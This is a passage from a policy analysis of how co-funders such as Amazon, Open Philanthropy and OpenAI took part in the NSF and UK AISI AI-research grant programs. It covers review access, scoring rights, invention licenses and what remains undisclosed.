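| Executive Order 14332 | Appointees review the call | Peer review is advisory | Appointees review awards | No direct limit |

For the most part, then, US law closely restricts who may select grantees but lets officials take topics and wording from others. The donation provision does restrict formal conditions on scope, and political appointees can now reject a call for proposals. But a program officer can still copy a co-funder's sentence word for word, and none of these rules requires NSF to publish its source.

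OMB's proposal would not change that. It would make grant recipients disclose whether anyone who worked on the grant proposal, or would work on the project, had been an employee of the agency in the previous two years. It would not make them disclose employment by a private co-funder.

Outsiders might be able to get the drafts through the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies can withhold internal deliberations, but in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court held that communications with outside groups pursuing their own interests are not internal. Someone requesting NSF's correspondence with a co-funder could cite that ruling. NSF could respond that a partner helping to pay for a program differs from a group competing for a government benefit, or that some of the correspondence is confidential business information.

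### Other transaction agreements and nonprofits

Some of these limits do not apply when an agency uses an other transaction agreement instead of an ordinary grant. Congress lets certain agencies make these agreements outside the normal rules for grants and purchases. DARPA, for example, may enter into research transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants". Officials and their partners can then negotiate many terms that standard rules would fix, including who owns inventions and how each party takes part in managing the work.

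A federal agreements officer still has to sign these agreements, and section 208 still applies to federal staff. But NSF's restriction on donations does not apply to DARPA, and a company that shares the cost could negotiate for a say in the technical direction. The public may also learn less, because the Pentagon can withhold for five years the proposals and technical information that partners submit in confidence. OMB's proposed rule covers financial assistance such as grants, cooperative agreements and loans, so it would not automatically apply to these agreements, though an agency could still choose to have political appointees review them.

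If the money goes through a nonprofit, the rules depend on whose money it is. A foundation that gives its own money to a nonprofit can restrict the money to a narrow topic and ask for a vote on the grantees. A nonprofit that distributes a federal grant has to follow the terms of the award and monitor the recipients. But its staff are not federal employees, so section 208 does not cover their choices, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act usually does not cover panels that the nonprofit runs independently. A nonprofit may therefore be able to give a co-funder a vote that NSF would find hard to justify. The agency can keep control by requiring its approval for each recipient.

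The proposed OMB rule would give agencies another kind of control over such nonprofits. The nonprofits would have to ensure that the researchers they fund do nothing that could significantly damage the reputation of the nonprofit, the agency or the federal government. If a researcher did such a thing, the nonprofit would have to consult the agency about ending the award. This could discourage safety researchers from publishing embarrassing findings about AI systems that the government uses.

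### How the UK differs

UK law leaves more of these choices to government departments, including the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which AISI belongs to. In the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, Parliament endorsed the Haldane principle, which holds that funders should assess the quality and likely impact of individual research proposals, for example through peer review, before deciding on them. That part of the act covers UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, and does not directly cover AISI. AISI therefore had more freedom to let its partners score applications to the Alignment Project, though the department's most senior civil servant still answers to Parliament for the department's spending.

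## Observer rules in two National Science Foundation programs

NSF kept its outside funders further from the scoring than AISI did, but their other rights differed greatly between its two joint programs. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems review, but NSF promised them only information from project reports afterwards. In the fairness program, Amazon saw almost nothing of the review. It then made its own agreements with the winners and could inspect their work and use their inventions for free.

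### What Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could see

In the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call, NSF wrote that the two funders would "only observe the review process" and have access to proposal and review information. Its examples of that information were panel summaries, which record a group of reviewers' views, and unattributed reviews, which are individual assessments without the reviewers' names.

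The word "only" understates this access. The observers could apparently compare reviews across the whole competition, including those of losing proposals, whereas an ordinary applicant receives the reviews of one proposal.

NSF did not define "observe" in that clause. The funders' staff may have sat in on panel meetings or only received the papers. If they attended, removing names from the written reviews gave reviewers little protection, because the observers could see who was speaking. The clause also leaves open whether an observer could answer a reviewer's question about what the funders had in mind when they agreed to a topic. Such an answer could change scores even though the observer had no vote.

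Observers could influence grant decisions without speaking. Open Philanthropy is a major funder of AI safety research, so some reviewers probably hoped to get grants from it and would have had a reason to praise the kind of work they thought it favored. A program officer who wanted the foundation to contribute again would have had a similar reason. There is no public evidence that anyone acted on these motives, and the reviewers may not have known who was watching.

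Proposals show what researchers want to do long before they publish, and reviews show what their peers think of the plans. A foundation could use that information to spend its own money better, for example by supporting a good project that NSF had turned down. Many applicants would welcome that. But the foundation's $5 million contribution would also have given it a detailed view of a $20 million competition, which it could use in grantmaking outside the program. NSF has not published the confidentiality terms that determine whether the funders could use proposals this way.

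The funders could observe the review only after the program's scope was set. NSF published the call in February 2023, took the first proposals in May, and used the same text for the second deadline in January 2024. The funders could have used what they learned from the first round in their informal advice before the second, or in deciding whether to pay for a third.

The funders' employees were banned from joining proposals, providing letters of support, or participating "via any other means", so a staff member could not read rival proposals while openly backing one of them. The ban applied only to employees, and researchers who already had grants from Open Philanthropy could apply on the same terms as everyone else.

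NSF's project reports cover accomplishments, participants and publications, so the funders could have used the information NSF shared from them to follow some projects for up to four years. Grantees also had to attend a yearly meeting on scientific and policy issues, but NSF did not state a role for the two funders in it.

### What Amazon could see and require

Amazon was not an observer in the fairness program. NSF did not give it proposals or reviews, only the number of proposals, the number of organizations that submitted them, and the number of proposals in each rating category. NSF kept this rule in the 2021 call. It did not explain why it later gave Open Philanthropy more access, but one likely reason is that Amazon employs researchers who work on the same problems and could profit from an applicant's unpublished ideas.

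Amazon's role began once NSF had picked the winners. NSF sent the company the winners' names, email addresses, institutions and budget requests. Each project then received an NSF grant and a separate contract or gift from Amazon. Each applicant had submitted a single budget without knowing who would pay for which part. The two funders told the winners how they would split the cost and asked for revised budgets.

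Amazon had no vote on the winners, but it may have been able to withhold about half of a project's money. There is no public sign that it ever did. In the 2021 call, NSF wrote that the funders "intend to jointly support each project" it selected, which is not a guarantee. Each funder would also manage its own agreements at its own discretion. Neither call specifies what would happen if Amazon and a university failed to agree on terms. NSF might have paid the whole cost, asked for a smaller project or dropped the project.

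Outsiders cannot easily check this, because NSF's public award list leaves out Amazon's contribution. The 2021 budget limits allow a rough estimate of that contribution. Applicants had to request between $600,000 and $1 million in total, so if the list showed $400,000 for a project, Amazon would have paid between $200,000 and $600,000, provided the final budget stayed within the limits. That range is too wide to show whether Amazon favored some projects over others.

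#### Contact with grantees

Amazon could require reports, meetings, phone calls and on-site reviews. NSF staff could join the calls and meetings. NSF told grantees to keep confidential information out of all of them, but a company that pays half the cost could still use a visit to explain which results it would like to see next.

Every team also had to send someone to the investigators' meetings and include the travel in its budget. In 2019, NSF planned two meetings a year, one in Washington and one in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. By 2021, it planned up to two, with the second "likely" in Seattle or online. Such meetings are common in NSF programs, and holding one in Seattle is weak evidence that Amazon controlled the research. But it made it easy for Amazon's staff to get to know the researchers and their students. Kautz told Nextgov that students on the projects might learn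 about job opportunities through Amazon's involvement, so recruitment may have been one of the company's reasons for taking part.

Amazon's researchers could advise a project if the grantee asked, or if NSF asked and the grantee agreed. They could also host student interns. They were not to control or direct the research, and grantees were free to ignore their advice. In 2019, Amazon could also offer grantees software and computing infrastructure, which they could decline.

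NSF tightened some of these terms over time. The 2019 call let Amazon provide prototypes, while the 2021 call let it refer grantees to publicly available software. The 2019 call also lacked the later limits on Amazon-affiliated people joining proposals. NSF may have been responding to critics or to practical problems in the early rounds.

Both calls also pointed researchers to the Amazon Research Awards, Amazon's own grant program, as a separate source of funding for fairness research. Amazon could therefore offer more support to a grantee whose work it liked, without asking NSF.

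#### Code and inventions

Grantees had to release their source code under a permissive open-source license, such as BSD or Apache. These licenses let a company build the code into a product without publishing the rest of the product's code. NSF ruled out licenses such as the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Both NSF and Amazon had to agree to any exception, so Amazon had a formal say in how researchers on a public program licensed their software. Amazon benefited from the permissive rule, but so did its competitors and other users of the code.

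The rule on inventions favored Amazon more directly. Researchers could apply for patents, but they had to give NSF and Amazon a free, worldwide, nonexclusive license that each could pass on to others. A competitor would have had to negotiate a license with the university. Grantees had to publish their results promptly, but they could delay publishing data and software long enough to file for a patent.

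| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Fairness in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside funders | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Amazon |
| Who chose the grantees | NSF | NSF |
| Watching the review | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Proposals and reviews | Access, without reviewers' names | Totals only |
| How the funder paid | Apparently through NSF | Contract or gift to each project |
| Project reports | NSF shares information from its reports | Amazon may require its own |
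| Advice to grantees | No stated role | If the grantee asks or agrees |
| Rights to inventions | No stated license for the funders | Free license for Amazon |
| Funder's employees on proposals | Barred | By 2021, only through a primary post elsewhere |

### Benkler's criticism and NSF's reply

In May 2019, Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler criticized the fairness program in a commentary in *Nature*. The Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019) quotes the commentary, and the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Industry Shaping the Future of AI?* reprints it at length.

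Benkler accepted that companies have data and expertise that researchers need, but he objected to letting them direct research on the harm their own products may do. He acknowledged that NSF would choose the grantees without Amazon's input, though he argued that Amazon still had the "contractual, technical and organizational means" to promote projects that suited its goals.

His second objection was that NSF, by lending Amazon the legitimacy of its review process, weakened public research as a counterweight to research that industry pays for. He also thought Amazon was getting this legitimacy cheaply. The whole $7.6 million program equaled about 0.03 percent of the company's research and development spending in 2018, and Amazon planned to pay only about half of it.

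Benkler was just as critical of Facebook's $7.5 million gift to an AI ethics center at the Technical University of Munich. The university reported that the gift had no conditions and that Facebook would have no seat on the center's advisory board. He still considered the risk of undue influence too great, because the gift was so large and the research directly concerned Facebook's interests. Better rules therefore probably would not have satisfied him. He wanted governments to spend more on independent research and to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers.

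NSF replied in an emailed statement, which AIwire published in *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019). NSF argued that partnerships bring real-world problems to university researchers and connect their students with industry. It said many other companies and agencies would benefit too, since it expected the projects to produce open-source tools, public datasets and widely accessible publications. It repeated that Amazon would have no role in selection, and added that Amazon's researchers could get involved only if a grantee asked or agreed. It also said Amazon was not seeking information that grantees didn't plan to share widely.

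Other researchers had raised related concerns before Benkler's commentary appeared. In the week of the program's launch, Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington told VentureBeat that the arrangement let Amazon "piggyback" on NSF's peer review. He also thought it was unclear what researchers would be responsible for once they submitted a budget to NSF. He saw more value in NSF's partnerships with Intel and VMware, which had tended to support grantees in using the companies' products. He advised Amazon to simply give the money to NSF.

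Amazon had an interest in the results. VentureBeat cited a test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Amazon's image-analysis system, Rekognition, wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. Amazon had also disputed a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found the system unreliable at identifying the sex of people with darker skin. Research on AI fairness could easily produce more such findings.

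### How far the rules answer the critics

NSF's reply is convincing on the choice of winners, because the rules gave Amazon no vote and no access to the proposals. But Benkler had already conceded this point.

He was right about the contractual means. NSF's reply did not mention Amazon's separate agreements, required reports, on-site reviews or patent license, although all were in the call it was defending. These terms gave Amazon regular contact with every project and a legal relationship with every grantee.

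It is less clear that Amazon could use them to promote particular projects. If Amazon paid a larger share of a project's budget and the total stayed the same, the project would get no more money but would depend more on Amazon, which could matter if the company threatened to end its contract. A gift with no further conditions would give Amazon much less leverage than a contract that paid in installments, but NSF let Amazon use either.

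The rules on advice and equipment protect grantees who don't want Amazon's help, but they do little to stop Amazon from favoring some of the grantees who want it. If ten teams asked for an adviser, the company could send its best people to the three whose work it found most useful without breaking any rule. Those teams might then publish more and have a better chance of winning their next grants.

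NSF's point about open results addresses the worry that Amazon would keep the research for itself, but it doesn't help much if researchers avoid certain questions. Someone considering an audit of Rekognition might hesitate if Amazon was going to pay half the cost and could visit the lab. NSF did not exclude such a project in either call, and reviewers might have rated it highly, but they can only judge the proposals they receive.

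The documents cannot settle Benkler's objection about legitimacy, because it depends on what people think public research is for. NSF does treat its credibility as something partners can benefit from, and its page for potential partners lists access to its "world-class merit review process" among the advantages. Someone who cares mainly about the amount of fairness research might consider this a good trade, because Amazon's contribution roughly doubled the money available. Benkler would reply that the extra research loses much of its value as a check on companies if one of them helped pay for it.

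Weber's proposal would have fixed some of these problems. If Amazon had simply donated to NSF, it would have had no contracts of its own with grantees and less opportunity to demand reports from them. But paying through NSF does not necessarily limit a funder's access to the review. Open Philanthropy seems to have paid that way, and it got far more access than Amazon did.

### Asking the grantees

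NSF's *Project Level Protocol for Treatment Projects* (2023) is an interview guide for an evaluation of the agency's industry partnerships. Interviewers were to ask grantees whether and how having a company as co-funder had influenced the proposed scope and structure of their project. They were also to ask about conflicting priorities and disagreements over intellectual property.

The evaluation was designed to compare jointly funded projects with projects on similar topics that NSF funded alone. NSF hired two outside research organizations, Westat and RAND, to carry it out, according to the agency's *Email for Partnerships*. The programs under study included NSF's partnerships with Intel on visual computing and with VMware on computing infrastructure, according to a notice posted by the American Economic Association. No results appear to be public.

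Interviews could reveal that a grantee changed a project to suit a partner, which neither a call for proposals nor a list of awards would show. But even good interviews would miss researchers who never applied because a company was involved, and grantees who want more money from that company have a reason to describe it kindly.

### Other NSF partnerships

NSF has no single rule about what a co-funder may do during review. It kept Amazon out of review and let Open Philanthropy observe, and it seems to have involved the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, its partner in the wildfire research program FIRE, more closely. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report*, people from both organizations who worked on FIRE credited its success partly to a "shared review process". The phrase might mean that the foundation's staff helped to judge proposals,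 or only that they read the same papers as NSF.

Demand for this kind of access may grow. In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists held a summit for NSF staff and leaders from 27 philanthropic organizations. Several of the ideas they discussed involved shared review and joint calls. Many of the philanthropies were new to working with federal agencies, and their leaders said they knew little about how NSF makes decisions. They wanted sample agreements and a list of possible arrangements, which suggests that the terms still vary between partnerships.

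Payment terms vary too. UIDP's *Industry-Government Joint Solicitations* (2022), a presentation from a network of universities and companies, compares several programs:

| Program | How the company or companies paid | Rights to inventions or software |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable digital infrastructure, with VMware | Separate agreement with each project | Open source or public dedication |
| Resilient next-generation networks (RINGS), with several companies | Annual contributions to NSF | License for the funding agency |
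| AI research institutes, with IBM | Annual donations to NSF | License for the funding agency |
| Fairness in AI, with Amazon | Separate agreement with each project | Shared with Amazon |

VMware paid grantees separately, as Amazon did, but UIDP lists no special license for VMware, so paying researchers directly did not automatically bring one. Amazon most likely asked for its license and NSF agreed, although NSF could also have offered it to attract a partner.

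The size of a company's contribution also varies. Boeing paid $11 million of the $21 million total in a partnership with NSF on workforce development and diversity in science, so NSF funded less than half of the program.

UIDP describes IBM's donations as "unrestricted", yet they supported one theme in the call for AI institutes, intelligent agents for cybersecurity. NSF seems to have found a way to accept money for a narrow topic under a law that requires donations to be unrestricted. It may have used a similar approach for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

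The two programs differ less in how they treat partners before a call comes out. According to UIDP, companies are encouraged to help discuss the scientific scope of joint solicitations. NSF, on its page for potential partners, similarly offers them the chance to create programs "aligned with shared priorities". These general descriptions don't show what Amazon or Open Philanthropy asked for, but they make it unlikely that NSF wrote either call alone and then looked for a co-funder.

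### What NSF has not published

NSF has not published its agreements with Amazon or Open Philanthropy, the drafts of the calls, or any account of what the observers did. No copy of the Open Philanthropy agreement released under the Freedom of Information Act appears to be online.

NSF's *Memorandum of Intent* (2026), a newer template for use with future partners, gives some idea of what such agreements contain. It is not legally enforceable and commits neither side to spend money. It leaves the details of any joint activity to a separate "Partnership Management Plan" or other written arrangement, so anyone requesting records would need to ask for those documents as well as the main agreement.

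The template also sets rules for observers like Open Philanthropy's. A partner's staff who see nonpublic NSF information must meet the same confidentiality and conflict-of-interest standards as NSF's staff and reviewers. NSF expects them to sign a form, and both sides keep copies. The template dates from April 2026, so it doesn't show what the observers of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems signed in 2023. If they signed something similar, the forms would show who had access, and perhaps whether any of them had ties to applicants.

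Even the full agreements might leave out the most important discussions. People who worked on FIRE recalled that the partnership developed through repeated conversations and informal understandings before the formal documents were complete. Emails and early drafts would probably show more about who chose the topics.

There was plenty of time for such conversations before the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, announced the call as the result of "a year of negotiation" and described Open Philanthropy's support as essential. If the support was essential, NSF could not have run the program as well alone, and the foundation would have had a strong bargaining position. But the post does not specify what the two sides negotiated. They may have spent much of the year on legal terms and budgets, since participants at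 the 2025 summit said that even nonbinding memoranda with NSF take months.

Records of Amazon's side may be easier to get from grantees. Public universities probably kept copies of their agreements with the company, and state public-records laws may cover them, although many of these laws exempt commercial information. Even a few agreements would show whether Amazon used gifts or contracts and whether it could stop paying partway through a project.

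The most useful records about the observers would be attendance lists for the panel meetings and any instructions NSF gave the observers. NSF would have good reasons to withhold reviewers' names and losing proposals, but it could release the instructions without revealing either. The instructions would show whether observers were allowed to speak.

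## Scoring by each funder in the Alignment Project

UK AISI told applicants in its guidance for the Alignment Project that each funder in the coalition, which included Amazon Web Services, "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". NSF, by contrast, let neither Amazon nor Open Philanthropy score proposals, and it did not let Amazon see any of the proposals in the fairness program.

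AISI did not explain how a funder's scores would affect which projects were funded. The funders could have chosen projects together, or each could have chosen which projects to support with its own money. Documents from the first round, which ran from July 2025 to February 2026, suggest a mixture of the two.

### Who wrote the research priorities

AISI's own staff seem to have written most of the research agenda. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, posted the section on cognitive science. Benjamin Hilton, its head of alignment, posted four more sections on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers.

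At least one outsider helped write the section on AI control, which covers ways to stop an AI system from causing harm even if it tries to (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025, *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)*). One of its five authors is "Buck", the forum name of Buck Shlegeris. He is one of the project's expert advisers and runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, which is not one of the funders.

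In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that some topics in the agenda got more detail mainly because its teams "or our collaborators" had worked on them. Many of the alignment questions therefore concerned debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their claims. Irving had been posting about debate shortly before the launch. AISI did not identify the collaborators, so a funder's researchers could have been among them.

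AISI also pointed applicants to lists of research ideas from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood. Anthropic was a funder, so applicants could take an idea from a funder's agenda and expect it to be in scope. This is weak evidence that funders steered the research, because AISI also included ideas from Google DeepMind, which was not a funder.

Applicants could propose anything that addressed either how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions or how to design systems that don't attempt them. Because the scope was so broad, a partner had little need to bargain for an extra topic, and the people who judged proposals had more influence over what the fund would support.

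The advisers' role is unclear. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes the project as "led by" its advisory board, a stronger claim than AISI's statement that the advisers would guide it. One board member, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onward, but it has not explained how it handled LawZero's application.

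### From expression of interest to award

Applications opened on July 30, 2025, and closed on September 10. On the first form, applicants had up to 500 words to describe the problem and their approach, 500 for the results they expected to deliver, and 200 for the budget.

AISI's research sponsors judged these expressions of interest on five criteria, and an application had to pass all of them:

- Relevance: the research fits the project's aims.
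- Feasibility: the plan is realistic for the time and money requested.
- Innovation: the approach is new and more than a small improvement on existing work.
- Actionability: the project has concrete outputs that someone could use.
- Capacity: the team and its resources are likely to deliver.

AISI asked applicants, under its actionability criterion, to give some thought to how their research "aligns with industry or regulatory needs". Usefulness to AI companies could therefore help an application even if no company scored it.

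AISI planned to announce the shortlist on September 17, a week after the deadline. The more than 800 applications, at up to 1,200 words each, could have totaled almost a million words. Staff could have started reading early, but many applicants probably applied near the deadline. If AISI kept to its schedule, it eliminated most of the applicants very quickly.

Each shortlisted team then worked with a research sponsor for three or four weeks. The sponsor could suggest changes to the scope, methods and budget, and checked the proposal before the team submitted it by October 15. To avoid "advocacy bias", AISI kept sponsors off the panel that assessed the full proposals. But sponsors had already decided which proposals the panel would see and had influenced their content.

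After the panel made its recommendations, a selection board was to make the funding decisions. UK AISI has used several names for the people involved at this stage: "Selection Board Panel" and "review committee" in the August clarifications, and "expert reviewers and a moderation board" in the February announcement. These may be the same people, but a moderation board could also be a group that only checks whether reviewers scored consistently.

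| Step | Who decided | Number of applications | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | | More than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries | |
| Shortlist | Research sponsors at AISI | 101 | About 1 in 8 |
| Award | Selection board, after assessment by the panel and possibly by funders | 60, in 8 countries | About 3 in 5 |

Overall, fewer than one in thirteen applications succeeded.

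AISI placed the sentence about funders' own criteria in its instructions for the second stage. Any partner that scored proposals would therefore have chosen among the 101 that AISI's staff had already approved, and could not easily have brought back one they had rejected.

### What the scoring clause permits

AISI could have combined the funders' scores with the panel's into a single ranking, and the board could then have spent all the funders' money on the proposals at the top. The next line of the guidance, that final decisions would be "based on this review(s)", fits this reading.

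Alternatively, each funder could have used its scores to decide which proposals to support with its own money. AISI's clarifications fit this reading slightly better. In them, AISI says that "certain funders" might apply "additional scoring methodologies", so some partners may have left the judging to AISI.

These arrangements differ in how much a company could influence public spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four panel members give proposal X an average of 7 out of 10 and proposal Y an average of 6.5, and there is only enough money for one. A company then gives X a 3 and Y a 9. If all five scores count equally, X falls to 6.2 and Y rises to 7. The board funds Y, and public money may pay for it.

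If each funder chooses separately, the company can pay for Y, but AISI will still fund X. The company fully controls its own contribution but has little effect on anyone else's. If it picks a proposal that AISI would otherwise have funded, the final list might be the same as if the company had donated without choosing, because AISI can spend the money it saves on the next proposal in its ranking.

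A partner whose score counts toward a common ranking could have more influence over the whole fund than a partner that picks its own projects, depending largely on how much its score counts. A company that gave one of twenty scores could rarely change a result, but it would have a veto if its low score blocked a proposal. AISI has not published the weights.

#### Access to applications

The eligibility statement also required applicants to let AISI and its partners process the information in their forms, and to supply whatever either needed for due diligence checks on matters such as finances and legal status. AISI and its partners reserved the right to remove applications that did not meet these requirements. This right was not meant for scientific disagreements, and it is unclear whether one partner could remove an application from the whole competition or only refuse to fund it.

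Access to the forms could be valuable in itself, because they described applicants' unpublished ideas. Anthropic employs researchers who work on many of the same problems as the applicants. AISI's guidance requires data processing to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, but that law protects personal information and does little to protect research ideas. AISI may have had private confidentiality agreements with its partners. There is no public evidence that any company misused an application, or that Anthropic or Amazon Web Services scored one.

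### Signs that some funders chose separately

Several details suggest that AISI did not pool all the money and distribute it under one set of rules. For instance, the grant agreement is between the grantee's institution and "the funder(s)", which suggests that some projects have one funder and others have several. If AISI had controlled all the money, it could have signed every agreement itself.

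AISI published its first clarifications on the day the fund opened and replaced them two weeks later, after a webinar for applicants. Comparing UK AISI's July version with the August one shows more differences between funders emerging:

| Subject | July 30, 2025 | August 13, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended project length | Four to six months for all projects | Four to six months if AISI pays directly; 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general |
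| Terms of the grant agreement | Not negotiable | Typically not negotiable |
| For-profit applicants | Certain funders accept them | Certain funders accept them, and may invest in exchange for shares |
| Limits on publication | No stated rule | Depend on the funding source and the project |

AISI's short limit on project length may reflect the UK government's annual budgets, which run to the end of March. Partners without that constraint could support longer work. Whatever its scientific quality, a two-year proposal would therefore have suited some funders much better than AISI.

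The publication rules also depended on the funder. AISI expected its standard reporting rules to cover most grants, but thought projects with venture capital might involve commercially sensitive information. It advised researchers to clarify any requirements "with the funder" before releasing results. This matters because a company funding the research could dislike a finding about its own systems. The advice shows that AISI had not ruled out approval rights over publication for all funders, but not that any funder asked for them.

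An earlier version of the guidance contains the same sentence on scoring, except that UK AISI wrote "application" instead of "applications". Most of the other edits were minor. For example, AISI removed some mentions of a £1 million maximum and made the two-week deadline for starting a project less strict.

#### Companies that applied

In its official grant listing, UK AISI warned for-profit applicants to expect additional terms that depended on the funding partners. Universities and nonprofits would typically receive grants, while companies might instead receive venture capital, an investment in return for part ownership.

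Any venture investment almost certainly involved a separate decision by the investor, because a panel of scientists cannot decide for an investor whether a company is worth buying into. AISI has not disclosed whether any such investments followed from the first round. The 60 awards it announced in February were grants.

#### Canada's four projects

Canada provides the best evidence of a funder with its own list. Its AI safety institute contributed through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity that runs the institute's research program. At the launch, this contribution was up to $1 million "specifically" for Canadian research (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*).

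In February 2026, CIFAR named the four projects it was supporting. Each would receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year comes to $660,000. Extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to $1.32 million, which is more than CIFAR originally offered.

The identical amounts suggest that CIFAR set its own terms, since AISI had promised to design each funding package case by case. CIFAR also counts the four projects among the sixteen in its own safety program. Amii, an Alberta institute where two of the grantees are fellows, also credited CIFAR's program with the funding, though it described the projects as part of the Alignment Project (Amii, 2026).

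Three of the four grantees already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, research positions in a program that CIFAR runs. CIFAR may have preferred people it knew, but it has given these chairs to many of Canada's leading AI researchers, so an independent panel could easily have picked the same people.

It is also unclear who chose the projects CIFAR funded. CIFAR could have scored the Canadian proposals and selected its favorites, or AISI's board could have chosen the winners and asked CIFAR to pay for some of the Canadian ones. CIFAR's four projects do not include LawZero, which is also based in Canada, so being Canadian was not enough to put a winning project on CIFAR's list. Another funder presumably paid for LawZero.

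The four teams also receive computing resources and expert support, so a single project can depend on CIFAR for cash, a cloud company for computing and AISI for advice.

### What each partner brought

By August 2026, UK AISI was listing sixteen organizations in the coalition, including itself. Only three of the contributions have published amounts:

| Partner | Contribution | Published restriction |
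|---|---|---|
| AISI | Grants and advice from its researchers; amount unpublished | Shorter recommended length for projects it funds directly |
| Canada's AI safety institute, through CIFAR | Up to $1 million | Canadian research |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million | None |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud credits | Can only pay for computing |
| Microsoft | Unspecified support | None |
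| Venture investors | Investment in companies; amount unpublished | For-profit applicants |
| Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and other partners | Unpublished | None |

If AISI's £27 million total includes the cloud credits at face value, these three contributions account for about £11 million of it. The other £16 million came from AISI and the remaining partners in unknown proportions. If the total excludes the credits, the remainder is about £21 million. Either way, outsiders cannot tell whether AISI paid more than half, so they can identify only some of the minority funders. OpenAI was one, at about a fifth of the total.

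Cloud credits give a partner a different kind of influence from cash. They are most useful for experiments that need a lot of computing and nearly useless for pen-and-paper mathematics. A large supply of credits could make such experiments easier to fund without anyone scoring them more highly. AISI's agenda worked against this effect by including many theoretical questions. By August 2026, AISI was also offering API credits, which pay for using a company's AI models over the internet. It has not disclosed which partners supplied them.

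#### What partners could get from grantees

AISI kept most of the routine contact with grantees. Its research sponsors would typically hold monthly calls with them. The project would pay grantees each month for work already done, after they had reported on agreed milestones. If a team could not finish, "the funder(s)" could end the grant or ask for part of the money back.

Grantees own their inventions but must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide license that it can pass on to others. This resembles the license Amazon received in the fairness program. But AISI doesn't specify in its clarifications whether every member of the coalition gets the same rights, so a company in the coalition might be able to use a grantee's invention for free even if it didn't fund that project.

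### OpenAI's late contribution

AISI had planned to notify all applicants by November 19, 2025. On November 27, Geoffrey Irving (2025) publicly appealed for more funders. He wrote that he and AISI's alignment team had reviewed more than 800 applications and found about 100 "very promising", which left a funding gap of £13 million to £17 million.

The number is close to the 101 on the shortlist, so AISI's staff apparently thought that nearly every shortlisted team deserved money. They had to choose more because funds were short than because they had doubts about quality.

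In February 2026, AISI announced £12 million more in funding, close to the bottom of Irving's range, but about 40 shortlisted proposals still received nothing. The panel may have rated some of them lower than the staff did, or some of the new money may have come with restrictions. Projects may also have cost more than Irving expected. If £15 million plus the gap would have covered 100 projects, the average would have been roughly £300,000, whereas £27 million for 60 projects averages £450,000.

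OpenAI supplied almost half of the new money. Its grant would cover about twelve projects at £450,000 each. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the grant would let AISI fund more projects that had already passed expert review, and that it did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process". OpenAI also said it wanted independent teams to explore ideas that might not fit any one company's plans, including research that would remain useful if today's leading methods stopped working.

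AISI announced the grant four months after applicants had submitted their full proposals, which supports much of this account. To shape the agenda, OpenAI would have needed private talks before the launch, and there is no evidence of any.

The remaining opportunity for influence was the choice among the promising proposals. Here OpenAI was in the strong position that Romer and Rosenthal's model describes, because AISI badly needed money and had said so publicly. AISI would have found it hard to refuse an offer of £5.6 million for a dozen particular projects from the shortlist, especially since it already considered almost all of them good. Its hopes of attracting other donors would have only somewhat limited OpenAI's leverage.

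OpenAI's statement implies that it did not use this advantage. The statement is a clear public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, but it is OpenAI's own account, and AISI has not published the grant's terms. OpenAI also did not say whether its staff had read any applications. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that joined the coalition at the same time, is helping to administer the grant, so it might hold some records showing which projects the money supported.

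The other companies have disclosed less. The UK government credited Microsoft with "additional support" without describing it. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon Web Services appears to have made a public promise like OpenAI's to stay out of selection. Both were partners from the start, so they had more time than OpenAI to use the right to score.

### A second round that did not open

When the UK government announced the first grants in February 2026, it expected a second round to open that summer. In March, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our priority research areas* still listed the second round for summer. By August, AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, and no rules or results for a second round have appeared.

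The change left outsiders without a second agenda to compare with the first. The comparison might have shown whether AISI's priorities moved toward those of its new partners, OpenAI and Microsoft. It would have been complicated, though, by AISI's stated plan to add detail to the less developed topics in future versions.

For the first round, AISI has not named the members of the selection board or said whether any partner had a seat on it. Nor has it disclosed which partners scored proposals, what criteria they used, or, with rare exceptions such as CIFAR's four projects, who paid for each project. Rejected applicants can supply little of this information because AISI gave individual feedback only to those on the shortlist.

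Listing the funder beside each of the 60 projects would be the easiest improvement. It would show whether companies had paid for work close to their own commercial interests, without exposing any reviewer or unsuccessful applicant. To find out whether a partner had redirected public money, outsiders would also need to see how counting that partner's scores changed the board's ranking.

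## Programs run through an intermediary

NSF and AISI ran their joint competitions themselves. In AI Forge, a council makes the decisions and the agencies leave the administrative work to Riverside Research, which posts the call, passes on the proposals and signs the contracts. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropies set up without government money, also began with an outside administrator, but this one was meant to put some distance between AI companies and the researchers who would test their models.

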